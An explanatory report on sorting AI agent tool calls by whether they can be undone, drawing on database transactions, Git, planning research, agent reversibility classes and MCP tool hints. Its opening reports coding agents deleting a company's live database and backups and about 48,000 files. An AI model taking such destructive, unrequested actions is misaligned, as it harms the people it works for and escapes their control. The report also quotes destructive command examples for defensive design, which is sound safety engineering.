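# Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone: transactions, version control and confirmation gates

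## What agents change, and why some of it cannot be undone

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to write software and run commands to finish a task a person has set. In April 2026 one such agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all volume-level backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single request to the company's cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

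Operations agents work on the same principle, but they run systems. They start servers, change databases and put new versions of a program into service. In either case, the language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and what the tool should do, such as run a shell command, execute a database statement or send a message. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which then picks the next step. One such request is an action, or tool call.

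External state is anything an action can change outside the agent's own working memory. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making agents' tool use more recoverable, lists code, databases, web forms, emails and other companies' online services among the things agents change this way. An orchestrator can return the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint, but doing so does not unsend an email or cancel a confirmed hotel booking.

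### Transactions, and why rollback ends at commit

Database engineers have worked on a narrower form of this problem since the 1970s. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of operations in which either all must take effect or none may.

A program that transfers $100 from an account holding $500 to one holding $200 makes two changes, a debit and a credit. After the debit and before the credit, the accounts hold $400 and $200, so $100 is missing from a total that should stay at $700. *A Transaction Model* (Gray, 1980) uses the same example, with "money is preserved" as the rule that this halfway state breaks. Jim Gray, a researcher at IBM, did much to define the transaction, and most of the vocabulary here comes from him or his colleagues.

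A database protects the transfer with a log. Before it overwrites either balance on disk, it writes that balance's old and new values to the log. If the machine fails halfway, the database uses the log after the restart to restore the old values, latest change first. This is called rollback. If both changes succeed, the database adds a commit record to the log, and from then on the transfer counts as done. In *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), Gray's former colleague Lindsay stresses that the step into the committed state has to be a single write to permanent storage. With a single write, a failure cannot leave it unclear whether the transfer was committed. The transfer therefore happens completely or not at all, a property called atomicity.

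Rollback works for mistakes as well as crashes. Gray (1981) pointed out in *The Transaction Concept* that a program can abort a transaction when the input or the data "looks bad". This requires nothing extra because the undo machinery is already there. Undoing mistakes is probably the more important use for agents, since a command can run without error and still be the wrong one.

But a transaction can be rolled back only until it commits. After that, a second property, called durability, ensures that its effects survive any later failure. The old balances may still be in the log, but the database gives up the power to undo because other people can now act on the new ones. Before commit, no other transaction has read the new balance, so the database can discard the $100 transfer without harming anyone. After commit, the recipient sees $300 and perhaps spends $50, leaving $250. Without the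 transfer, she would have $150. Restoring the old balance of $200 would cancel her purchase along with the transfer and leave her with $50 too much.

The correct remedy is a new debit of $100, which reduces the balance from $250 to $150. Gray called such a follow-up a compensating transaction. His example was an underpaid worker who receives a second payment for the difference. He took the idea from contract law, where a signed deal binds both sides and the parties repair a bad one through a further deal or the courts.

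Compensation usually doesn't restore the earlier state completely. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation to the traveller. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel, but the traveller must pay a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned another guest away in the meantime. Designers call a long task a saga when they give every step its own compensating action. The email in this example can't have one, because the traveller will still have read it even if the agent sends a correction.

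### Gray's three kinds of action

Gray's 1981 paper classifies actions by what a system has to do about them when a transaction aborts. The email and the bank balance fall into different classes.

An *unprotected* action "need not be undone or redone". Gray's examples are operations on temporary files and the sending of intermediate messages; an agent's equivalent would be writing test output to a scratch file. A *protected* action "can and must be undone or redone". Ordinary database changes are protected actions, such as an agent's correction of a customer's address inside an open transaction. A *real* action, "once done", cannot be undone. Gray's examples involve cash dispensers and airplane wings; an agent's equivalent would be sending an email to a customer.

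Gray also listed the commitment of a transaction as a real action. Rollback can therefore undo the address correction before the transaction commits but not afterward, although the correction itself has not changed. Whether an action can be undone depends on the system in which it runs and on when someone tries to undo it, and a list of dangerous command names includes neither of these facts.

The 1980 paper uses simple notation to show why a single real action matters so much to a longer task. A task is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and −aᵢ is the action that undoes aᵢ. To back out after three steps, the system runs −a₃, −a₂, −a₁. This works as long as every step has an undo, and some have none (Gray's example is John eating a cake). If aₖ is the first action without an undo, Gray called everything before it the prelude and everything from aₖ onward the commitment. A system can run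 the prelude, undo it and start again as often as it likes, but once aₖ has run, the system can only go forward.

So the order of steps matters. An agent that first emails all customers about a new feature and then changes the database to support it has no prelude. If it makes the database change in an open transaction and sends the emails last, it can abandon the work at any point before the first email. Gray's design went further by holding back every real action until the commit.

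Lindsay added that real actions cannot be undone but can be compensated. For a missile that has been fired, he jokingly suggested, the compensation might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". That corrects the inventory but does nothing for anyone the missile hit. Gray's third kind, real actions, includes both the missile and any ordinary step outside the database that a modest fee would put right. The category is adequate for his purpose, which was to tell a database what to do on abort, but anyone deciding which actions an agent may take unattended will want to tell the two apart.

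### Version control

Another way to make changes recoverable is never to overwrite anything. Gray noted that accountants had followed this rule for centuries, correcting the books by adding an entry and leaving the old figures legible. Computer systems also kept old data when they ran on cards and tape, because writing a new tape was easier than rewriting the old one. Disks made it easy to change data in place, and most systems began overwriting it for speed.

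Version control gives programmers something close to it for their own files. Git, the most common system, stores a project's history in a *repository*, which on a programmer's own machine is normally a hidden folder next to the project's files. A *Git commit* is a snapshot of those files, stored with a note, a date and a link to the snapshot before it. New snapshots leave the old ones in place, so a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file with one command. A *branch* is a name that points to the latest Git commit in one line of work and moves forward with each new one. Two people can each work on their own branch and combine the results later. A *remote copy* is the same repository on another machine, often at a hosting service such as GitHub. Programmers "push" their new Git commits to the remote copy and "pull" other people's from it.

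Commits in databases and Git have nearly opposite effects on recovery. A database commit ends the period in which the system can roll back, whereas a Git commit creates a point to which someone can later return. Git can restore only what has gone into it, so if an agent overwrites an afternoon's edits that the programmer never added, the repository has no copy of them.

A Git repository is itself a set of files on a disk, so an agent that deletes files can also destroy the history needed to restore them. SC Media UK reported in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* that an agent mistakenly deleted about 48,000 files and damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history was unrecoverable. Developers on Reddit blamed the lack of a remote backup.

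### Why an agent's task is not a transaction

An agent's work mostly does not come with built-in rollback, even though it runs on databases and Git.

Suppose an agent gets a routine request to add a phone number to the customer records. It edits the program's files through the shell, a text interface that people and programs use to give a computer commands. It commits the changes to Git and pushes them to the remote copy. It then emails the support team that the new field is ready. Finally, it tries to alter the customer table in the database, but this step fails.

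The database rolls back its own changes, but its log covers only its own tables, so the other three effects remain. The program in the remote copy now refers to a field that does not exist, and the support team has a false message. Git can restore the old files if someone runs the command, but a database failure does not trigger that. The shell keeps no general record of what a file contained before a command changed it. The mail server may have a record of the delivery, but that record cannot be used to reverse it.

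In the bank transfer, one commit record settled both changes at once. The shell, Git, the database and the mail server have no shared log to hold such a record. Two-phase commit, a database method, can tie several systems to one decision, but each system must be able to prepare its change and then wait for the outcome. Ordinary shell commands and mail servers can't do this.

Each step also tends to become final on its own. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that common orchestrators treat a tool's effect as settled once the tool returns. Many database tools behave similarly by default, committing each statement as soon as it finishes unless the user explicitly opens a transaction. A task of twenty tool calls therefore behaves like a series of separate small transactions, most of them already committed by the time the agent discovers a problem.

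Even a tool's response doesn't reliably show what the tool has done. One fault that Mohammadi and colleagues inject in their tests occurs after a tool has acted but before it has responded. If the tool was emailing a customer, the agent receives an error even though the email has been delivered, and a naive retry sends it again. Some agents also try several plans at once and keep the best, but the plans they drop have made real tool calls too. An agent that books two hotels to compare them, for example, is left with both bookings.

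### Allowed, harmful, undoable

People often confuse whether an action can be undone with authorization (whether the agent is allowed to take it) and severity (how much harm it can do). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

In everyday office work, whether an agent is allowed to do something is separate from whether it can be undone. If a company tells its agent to email 300 invoices, the agent has permission, but nobody can recall the invoices once they are sent. If the same agent later edits a file in a project it was told to leave alone, it has broken a rule, but one command undoes the edit if the file is in Git and nobody has changed it since.

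The PocketOS case illustrates the difference between authorization and severity. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. By that account, nobody had asked for the deletion. Yet Computing reported that the provider's system accepted the request, so the agent was technically able to carry it out. "Allowed" can mean that the credentials permit an action or that the person in charge wants it, and a credential check tests only the first. Conversely, an agent that opens the canteen menu in a folder closed to it exceeds its permissions but harms no one.

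Severity and reversibility are probably the pair that people confuse most, because the worst accidents tend to be both grave and permanent. But a misspelt greeting in a sent email is also permanent, and it hardly matters. Suppose an agent overwrites the account numbers in a payroll file on Monday, and salaries go out on Friday. If nobody intervenes, the whole staff goes unpaid. If someone notices on Wednesday, restoring the file from a backup takes a few minutes. On Saturday the backup still restores the file, but it doesn't recover the wages already paid into other people's accounts.

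## Deciding what counts as undone

Restoring the payroll file on Saturday undoes the mistake if the company compares only the file, but not if it also compares its employees' bank balances. Anyone who says an action can be undone therefore has to specify which things must return to their earlier condition and from which starting points the undo works.

### Exact undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give a strict definition. An action a has an exact inverse a⁻¹ if running a and then a⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing:

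exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec(a) is the change that a makes to external state, the circle means the right-hand change comes first, and id is the change that leaves everything as it was. One of the paper's examples is creating a file and then deleting it. The definition leaves out the agent's own memory.

Almost no action can be undone in the literal sense. Suppose an agent adds a line to a source file and then removes it. The file's contents are the same as before, but its modification time has changed, and a build program that uses modification times to decide what to recompile may repeat work. The system log may have two new entries, and a colleague who had the file open may have read the line.

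In practice, undo is exact when the inverse returns the *measured state* to what it was. The measured state is a list, made in advance, of what to compare. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested how well various agent actions can be reversed in *Can You Undo It?*, and made such a list for each kind of system. For a database, they compared the tables' structure and rows but ignored how the database arranges them on disk.

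The list of what an undo must restore should include whatever someone relies on. It normally leaves out logs, because erasing the record of a mistake would make the mistake harder to investigate. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an e-mail server whose administrators could undo their own errors, and they chose their list with the server's users in mind. They counted it as a discrepancy if a message that a user had already seen was missing or altered after an undo, but not if the order of messages had changed, because mail programs usually sort the inbox anyway.

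Sometimes a looser standard is enough. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues call an action rectifiable if some sequence of steps can restore every fact that was true before, even if a few new facts are also true afterward. Installing a program is rectifiable in this sense if the agent can remove it and leave behind only an empty settings folder. But they assume that no later action or goal needs a fact to be false. A leftover lock file violates that assumption, because some programs treat it as a sign that another copy is already running.

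### Undo that works only from some starting states

Deleting a file exactly undoes creating it only if the new file did not replace an older one of the same name, because deleting the new file does not bring the older one back. Zhai and colleagues' other example, setting and unsetting a flag, has the same weakness. If the flag was already set, unsetting it does not restore its original state.

Automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another, has precise terms for reversibility. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues define a state s as the set of facts that are true at one moment and write a[s] for the state after action a. The action is reversible in s if some sequence of actions π leads back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s. It is *universally* reversible if such a sequence exists for every state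 in which the action can run, and universally *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence works for all of them. Daum and colleagues add a middle case, in which an undo exists for every state that can actually arise. This is usually enough for an agent, because its project can never be in the other states.

Whether renaming a file can be undone depends on the starting state. If an agent runs `mv draft.txt final.txt` and there was no final.txt before, the reverse command restores everything. If there was one, `mv` normally replaces it without asking, and the reverse command brings back draft.txt but not the old final.txt. The agent can't work out the lost contents from the folder, because it looks the same afterward whatever the old file contained.

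Med, Chrpa and colleagues prove this for actions in general in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. Every action has a precondition, a set of facts that must hold before it can run. If the action overwrites a value that the precondition does not fix, at least two different states lead to the same result, and no single undo procedure can reliably restore the right one.

A rename tool can avoid this problem in two ways. It can refuse to run when final.txt already exists, so that the reverse rename undoes every rename it performs. Or it can first copy the old final.txt somewhere else. The contract and the recipe then leave different saved copies, so the undo can restore the right one.

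An undo may also depend on luck. In an example from Med and colleagues, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, so this undo is only *weak*, meaning that it might work. Closing the door first stops the draught and makes the undo *strong*, meaning that it always succeeds eventually, even if the door takes several tries to close. An agent that gives up a user name on a public website has a weak undo, since it can reclaim the name only if nobody else has taken it.

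Med and colleagues checked the actions in 20 standard planning problems, which are small artificial worlds with completely known rules. In an average problem, about 32% of the actions had a single undo guaranteed to work from every state, and about 33% could not be undone from any state. Their methods could not classify most of the remaining third. Morak and colleagues show that no general procedure can determine, under arbitrary conditions, whether an action with parameters, such as "load package p into truck t", can be undone. The problem becomes solvable once the set of objects is fixed.

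*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) examines undo for administrators of cloud systems, who can lose all the data on a virtual disk by accidentally deleting the disk. Less drastic operations can also be hard to reverse. According to Daum and colleagues, many of them require a server restart, which may overwrite settings that the provider's interface cannot restore. Whether this happens depends on how the server was set up, and it cannot be determined from the operation's name.

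*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the planning approach to agents' tool calls. A person lists in advance which tool reverses which, sometimes with a condition attached, and the program accepts a conditional inverse only if its condition holds in the current state. Kang and colleagues call the resulting undo sequence a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". That seems right, because the list may contain errors and the program never tests the inverses by running them.

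### Three requirements and a deadline

Waghmare and Sufi reduce the question to three requirements that someone can check for a particular action.

The first is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. A log entry recording only that an agent overwrote a file at 14:02 does not qualify. Sometimes the only full record is in the agent's memory, because the agent read the whole file before changing it. If an orchestrator then resets that memory to recover from a mistaken change, it destroys the record.

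The second requirement is that whoever is to undo the action must already have the authority to restore the earlier state without another person's help. An agent may have permission to remove a user's access to a project but not to grant it, so it can remove a colleague's access by mistake and be unable to restore it, even if it has a record of exactly what access she had.

The third, and the hardest to pin down, is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent moves a meeting, the calendar may notify ten guests, and moving the meeting back does not retract those notifications. Waghmare and Sufi treat content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, but ignore notifications that merely accompany a change. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Brown and Patterson were stricter in one respect. They counted anything a user had already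 seen, whether or not anyone had meant to send it. Their server put an explanation and an apology in the user's mailbox only if an undo changed a message the user had already seen.

All three requirements can hold at first and fail hours later, so an undo also has a deadline. One limit is how long the saved copies last. Brown and Patterson's storage system could hold 31 snapshots covering up to a month, with as many as 20 from the past day. That left about 11 for the earlier weeks, so an administrator who discovered an old mistake had fewer points to return to, and after a month had none. Waghmare and Sufi want anyone who relies on a saved copy to declare how long it will last. They also want confirmation, before the action runs, that the copy exists.

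Other people often set the deadline for undoing an action, long before any copy expires. In the payroll example, the deadline is Friday's payment run. Brown and Patterson found a way to postpone one such deadline. When a mail server wrongly rejects a message because of a configuration error, the sender normally gets a final failure notice and may telephone instead, so delivering the message later could cause confusion. Their server immediately sent a notice that delivery had failed but would be retried, and it delayed the final notice, typically for four hours. If the administrator fixed the error within that time, the message arrived late.

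### Later writers

None of the three requirements covers the case where a colleague on the same team changes the file after the agent does. She isn't an outsider, and the old version is still on record, but if the agent restores that version, it erases her changes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four short text files that differed in their characters (plain ASCII or Unicode) and line endings. They ran each file through four scenarios under each of three recovery policies, which gave 48 observations. The first policy always restored the saved original. The second, a guard, restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones. If the two sets of changes did not overlap, it removed the agent's and kept the rest.

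| Scenario | Whole snapshot | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit to a separate paragraph | Erases the later work | Defers and keeps the later work | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later work | Defers and keeps the later work | Defers and keeps the later work |
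| No saved copy available | Agent's edit does not run | Agent's edit does not run | Agent's edit does not run |

All four files behaved the same way in every cell, so the 48 observations amount to about ten distinct results. Whenever the whole-snapshot policy ran, it restored the file's original bytes, which meets the definition of exact undo. But it also erased the colleague's work in all eight trials that had any. A test of an undo therefore needs to check both that the mistaken change is gone and that later legitimate changes have survived. The bank transfer needed both checks too, because restoring the old balance would have cancelled the recipient's purchase.

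A merge can pass both checks and still leave a broken file. Suppose an agent renames a function, and a colleague then adds code that uses the new name. The two edits are in separate places, so the merge restores the old name and keeps her code, which now calls a function that does not exist. The experiment could not reveal this problem because it used plain text. The writers also took turns, so it did not test what happens when a colleague saves her file between the guard's check and the restore. She may still lose her work in that case.

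Brown and Patterson protected later work differently. Restoring a mail server from a backup loses all the mail that has arrived since, so their server logged what each user asked it to do, such as delivering or deleting a message. To recover from a mistake, the administrator rewound the whole system to a snapshot, repaired the error, and had the server replay the logged requests. Some requests no longer made sense after the repair. If the repair changed a message that a user had deleted because of what it said, the server cancelled the deletion and told the user. The method can preserve a great deal of later work, but only if every request is logged from the start, and an agent's shell commands normally aren't.

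### One action with several outcomes

An agent that closes a browser tab may lose the text of a half-written form, even though the action looks harmless and the agent might only be tidying up. Waghmare and Sufi typed short drafts into five kinds of editor in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, then closed the tab. They tried to recover the text by either opening the page's address again or using the browser's function for restoring a closed tab.

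| Editor | Open the address again (all three browsers) | Restore the tab (Chromium, Firefox) | Restore the tab (Safari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, nothing saved | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Text box, saved for the current session only | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Text box, saved after every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
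| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The action and the drafts were the same in every test condition, but the text that came back depended on how the page stored it and how someone tried to recover it. The researchers also fully restarted Chromium and Firefox. Only the text boxes that had saved lasting data recovered any text with the same user profile, and none did with a fresh one. An agent that starts each session with a fresh profile would therefore recover nothing after a restart.

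Each result is based on two drafts, with each case tried twice, and the repeats always gave the same result. The comparison between browsers is weaker because Safari ran on an ordinary desktop while the other two ran without a visible window, so the difference in tab restoring may not come from Safari itself. A result of "empty" also doesn't prove that the text was gone from the disk. Still, it would be a mistake to give "close tab" one fixed label, since in Chromium the user lost nothing from a plain text box but lost the whole draft in a rich text editor.

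### One edit under five conditions

An agent overwrites prices.csv, a shop's price list, and the new version gives a $40 lamp a price of $4.

Suppose the orchestrator saved a copy before the edit, the agent has permission to write to the folder, and nobody has used the new list. The agent can then write the copy back. The edit is *restorable*, meaning the agent can bring back the earlier state exactly with authority it already has.

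Now suppose a colleague has since added a chair at the bottom of the list. Writing the whole copy back would delete the chair, but a three-way merge corrects the lamp's price and keeps the chair, so the edit is still restorable. If she had changed the lamp's price to $45 herself, the merge would keep her price.

In another case, the only copy is in a backup that an administrator has to open. The backup would restore the contents just as exactly, but the agent cannot use it on its own. If the administrator needs half an hour and the shop accepts that, the edit is *compensable*, meaning that someone can reach an accepted equivalent with a known, limited amount of time and effort.

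The agent may instead have its own copy of the old list, but the shop's website has already loaded the new one and twelve customers have bought the lamp. Restoring the file stops further sales at $4 but doesn't cancel those twelve orders. If the shop honours them, it gives up $36 on each lamp, or $432 in total. The edit is compensable if the owner accepts that loss.

Finally, suppose nobody saved a copy, and the old list was the only written record of prices that staff had agreed with suppliers by telephone. Some of those prices are now lost for good, so the edit is *irreversible*.

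The agent ran the same command every time. Before running it, the agent could have found out whether a copy existed, who could restore it, and when the website would next load the list, but it could not have known whether a colleague would edit the file or how many customers would buy a lamp. Classifying an action in advance therefore requires some prediction. If the website loads the list at midnight, the command can safely be labeled "restorable" only when someone is likely to notice the $4 lamp before then.

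## Choosing the classes and assigning a tool call to one

A label such as "restorable" is useful only if it changes what happens next. For example, someone has to accept the consequences of a compensable action, and objecting to an irreversible action is useful only before it runs. A fourth class, *read-only*, covers actions that change nothing outside the agent, so nobody has to plan how to undo them.

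### Four published schemes

In April 2026 Zhai and colleagues proposed almost the same four classes under the names idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The first name is unfortunate. They use it for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database, but the formula they attach to it is weaker:

exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a)

This formula is the ordinary definition of *idempotent*, which means that running an action twice has the same effect as running it once. Reading a file satisfies it, and so does deleting one, because deleting it again changes nothing. The documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, includes an example tool that deletes a user account and is labeled both destructive and idempotent. An orchestrator that ran every idempotent action without asking for confirmation would delete the account.

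Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, numbered R0 to R4. Four of them correspond to read-only (R0), restorable (R1), compensable (R2) and irreversible (R4). R3, "hard to recover", covers actions whose recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. An edit to the price list whose only backup is held by an administrator would belong in R3. With four classes, the same edit is compensable if the administrator's time is known and acceptable, and otherwise irreversible.

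Waghmare and Sufi use R3 for actions whose mistakes the agent cannot repair alone, which gives a supervisor advance notice. As a matter of policy, they also put changes to access rights, credentials and availability in R3, even where the agent could reverse them in a second. They acknowledge that an R3 label can therefore mean either that recovery is difficult or only that the subject is sensitive.

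*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that operates ordinary applications through their screens and lets the user ask for a rollback. It classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Reads have no class because there is nothing to roll back, which makes the scheme less useful for deciding in advance what an agent may do freely. Its strength is that each class determines what a rollback does. TaskVM clicks reversible steps back, for example by unticking a box, and follows a compensatable step with a second action, such as a cancellation note. It locks irreversible items and marks them with a badge so that the user does not expect an undo. A label doesn't guarantee that recovery works. In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it.

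Financial firms may want finer distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes, from reading records (A1) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12). These follow the permissions that a bank already manages, so the bank can define a permitted set and a prohibited set for each agent and check both against the agent's actual access. The drawback is that the scale combines reversibility with consequence. Changing permissions falls under A11, "irreversible and risk-amplifying", although an administrator can often change a permission straight back. A12 does cover a case that four classes miss. An agent may be able to withdraw credentials it gave to another agent, but that does not undo what the other agent did in the meantime.

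| Class | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Yang and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Idempotent | R0 | None | A1 read, A2 analyse |
| Restorable | Reversible | R1 | Reversible | A3 draft, A4 recommend, A5 write internal records |
| Compensable | Compensable | R2; R3 if the cost is known and acceptable | Compensatable | A6 commit internally, A8 transact within limits |
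| Irreversible | Irreversible | R4; R3 if the effort is open-ended | Irreversible | A7 communicate externally, A9 move funds, A10 file with regulators, A11 change access or infrastructure |

The match in the last column is approximate. A12 has no row because its class depends on what the new agent does. Other researchers sort actions for different purposes. Mohammadi and colleagues sort them to find which effects an orchestrator can hold back, and Kang and colleagues score calls.

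The schemes use similar names for their classes but sort some actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and Yang and colleagues treat a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule counts any such message to an outsider as irreversible. The disagreement is about who decides whether a correction is good enough. A correction is usually enough for a wrong meeting time but never for a message containing a customer's medical records. A classifier that cannot assess a message's contents should probably treat all messages to outsiders as irreversible.

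### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also use their classes to describe a whole task T with one number, the *reversibility ratio*:

ρ(T) = (read-only and restorable tools available for T) / (all tools available for T)

If nine of an agent's twelve tools are read-only or restorable, its ratio ρ is 0.75, which can be calculated before the task starts. Zhai and colleagues infer from this ratio that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)·n actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

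That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For 20 actions at a ratio of 0.75, the formula gives at least five hard-to-undo actions, but an agent that reads files 19 times and sends one email has performed only one. Adding another search tool also raises the ratio without making any of the agent's other actions easier to undo. The ratio is a reasonable way to compare two sets of tools for the same job, but it is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

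The classes are more useful than the ratio. In Zhai and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated user contradicted an earlier instruction partway through a task, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner. Their program found the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instruction and went back to just before it, keeping all earlier work. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the program discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. The quality of the results was about the same, at 3.07 on a five-point scale for the program and 3.17 for starting over. But the tools were simulated and already had their classes attached, so the experiment doesn't show how to assign classes to real tools.

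### The assignment procedure

Waghmare and Sufi have published rules for assigning a class to a tool call, along with a program that applies them. In order, the steps are:

1. Start with the class of the broadest effect the tool can have. A tool that runs any shell command starts as irreversible, because some shell commands are.
2. Compare the call's arguments with a list of narrow rules in a fixed order, and apply the first rule that matches. One rule might lower a file-editing tool to read-only when its preview option is on. If no rule matches, keep the starting class.
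3. If the call has several effects, let the worst one decide.
4. Treat an unknown tool as irreversible.
5. Lower the class on account of a saved copy only after confirming that the copy exists. If saving fails, return to the class from before this step.

Most of the danger lies in the argument rules in step 2. A rule that lowers a call's class should describe a specific safe form, because checking only that a dangerous word is absent can let other destructive commands through. For instance, a rule that passes any shell command without `rm` in it would pass `find . -delete`, which deletes every file under the current folder. A rule that accepts only `ls` followed by one plain folder name is much less likely to pass a harmful command.

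The saved copy in step 5 counts only for the state it contains. If a call overwrites a private file and also makes a payment, a copy of the file cannot reverse the payment, so the call's class still depends on its worst effect. Waghmare and Sufi also let an organisation lower a class for other documented reasons, but never for an action that discloses information to outsiders. They assume that the call does what the agent requested, so their classes do not cover a tool that malfunctions.

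The two researchers tested their program on 738 combinations of rules and inputs, and it gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the test shows only that the program follows the rules, which could still be wrong.

### Why SELECT does not prove a read

SELECT is the standard database command for retrieving rows. Waghmare and Sufi warn against classing every statement that begins with it as read-only, because a SELECT can call functions, and a function can do anything its author programmed. In the database system PostgreSQL, `SELECT archive_orders()` might move or delete thousands of rows if a colleague has written a function of that name. `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(4127)` disconnects another user, and `SELECT * INTO old_orders FROM orders` creates a new table. Some database tools also accept several statements at once, so the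 rule would class `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE orders` as read-only even though it deletes a table.

A database login without write permission is better evidence that a statement only reads data than the statement's first word is. But a PostgreSQL function can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so a query through that login may still change data. A careful rule would accept only queries that select plain column names from a list of known tables, and leave every other query in its starting class.

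### Six calls

The table applies the procedure to six requests from an agent that maintains a small company's software. The file and purchasing tools start out classed as irreversible because the file tool can overwrite a file that has no copy and some purchases are final.

| Call | Starting class | What decides | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell: `grep tax_rate settings.py` | Irreversible | A rule accepts `grep` with one plain word and one file name | Read-only |
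| Overwrite settings.py | Irreversible | A saved copy exists, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has used the new version | Restorable |
| Buy a $90 software licence | Irreversible | A rule covers this seller, which refunds all but $10 within 14 days | Compensable for 14 days |
| Database: `SELECT archive_orders()` | Irreversible | No rule covers the function | Irreversible |
| Shell: `ls reports && rm -r drafts && mail -s June client@example.com < reports/june.txt` | Irreversible | The email is the worst effect | Irreversible |
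| Fetch a web page after reading a customer's record | Read-only | The request could carry the customer's data to an unapproved site | Irreversible |

The fifth call joins three commands with `&&`, which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded. Listing the reports is read-only, and deleting the drafts folder is restorable if the orchestrator has saved a copy. Sending the email is irreversible, so the whole call is too. If the agent made three separate calls, the listing and the deletion could go ahead while the email waited for approval.

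To classify a chain like this, a program first has to find all its parts, and searching the text for keywords is an unreliable way to do that. The open-source program doover, which saves the affected files before an agent's shell command runs, parses the command, following chains, redirected output and quotation marks. It treats as potentially destructive anything it cannot fully work out, such as a command that the shell assembles only while running.

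In the sixth call, reading the record changes nothing, and fetching a web page usually changes nothing either. But a web address can contain text, and if the agent puts the customer's phone number in it, the fetch sends that number to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's program therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, the program classifies any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

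The same problem can arise across several agents. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they carry out an action that none could perform alone, so a bank that classifies each agent separately would miss it. Hsu and colleagues want the bank to record the combined action and test the agents as one system.

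### Tool hints

Writing rules for every tool takes a lot of work, so it would help if tools came with labels that a classifier could use. Many tools already have some. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client*, the program on the agent's side, calls them. Since March 2025, the standard has let a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from the project, lists the hints with their default values.

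| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additive | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems, such as the web | True |

The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them assumes that an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes and may reach outsiders.

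None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines a tool as non-destructive if it makes only additive updates. Sending an email arguably only adds something, so a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive even though nobody can take the message back. The code in Glama's *write file* marks a tool that overwrites files as destructive, but an overwritten file can be restored if a usable copy exists.

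People also interpret the word "destructive" differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the hint means that a tool performs irreversible actions, which is not its definition. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how MCP software asks for approval, counts sending, publishing and paying as destructive, along with deleting and overwriting. That list is sensible for deciding when to ask a person, but it is probably broader than the one many tool developers have in mind.

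The hints don't cover how to reverse an action, who has the authority to do so, what it would cost or how long it can be reversed. They also apply to a whole tool, so a shell tool has the same hints when it lists a folder as when it deletes one. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether hints should be allowed to change while a tool is in use. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), one proposal would add a reversibleHint for effects that can be undone. This would help, but a yes-or-no hint still wouldn't show who can undo the action or until when.

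A dishonest server operator can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so the standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A hint should therefore lower a tool's class only if the user has a reason to trust whoever runs the server.

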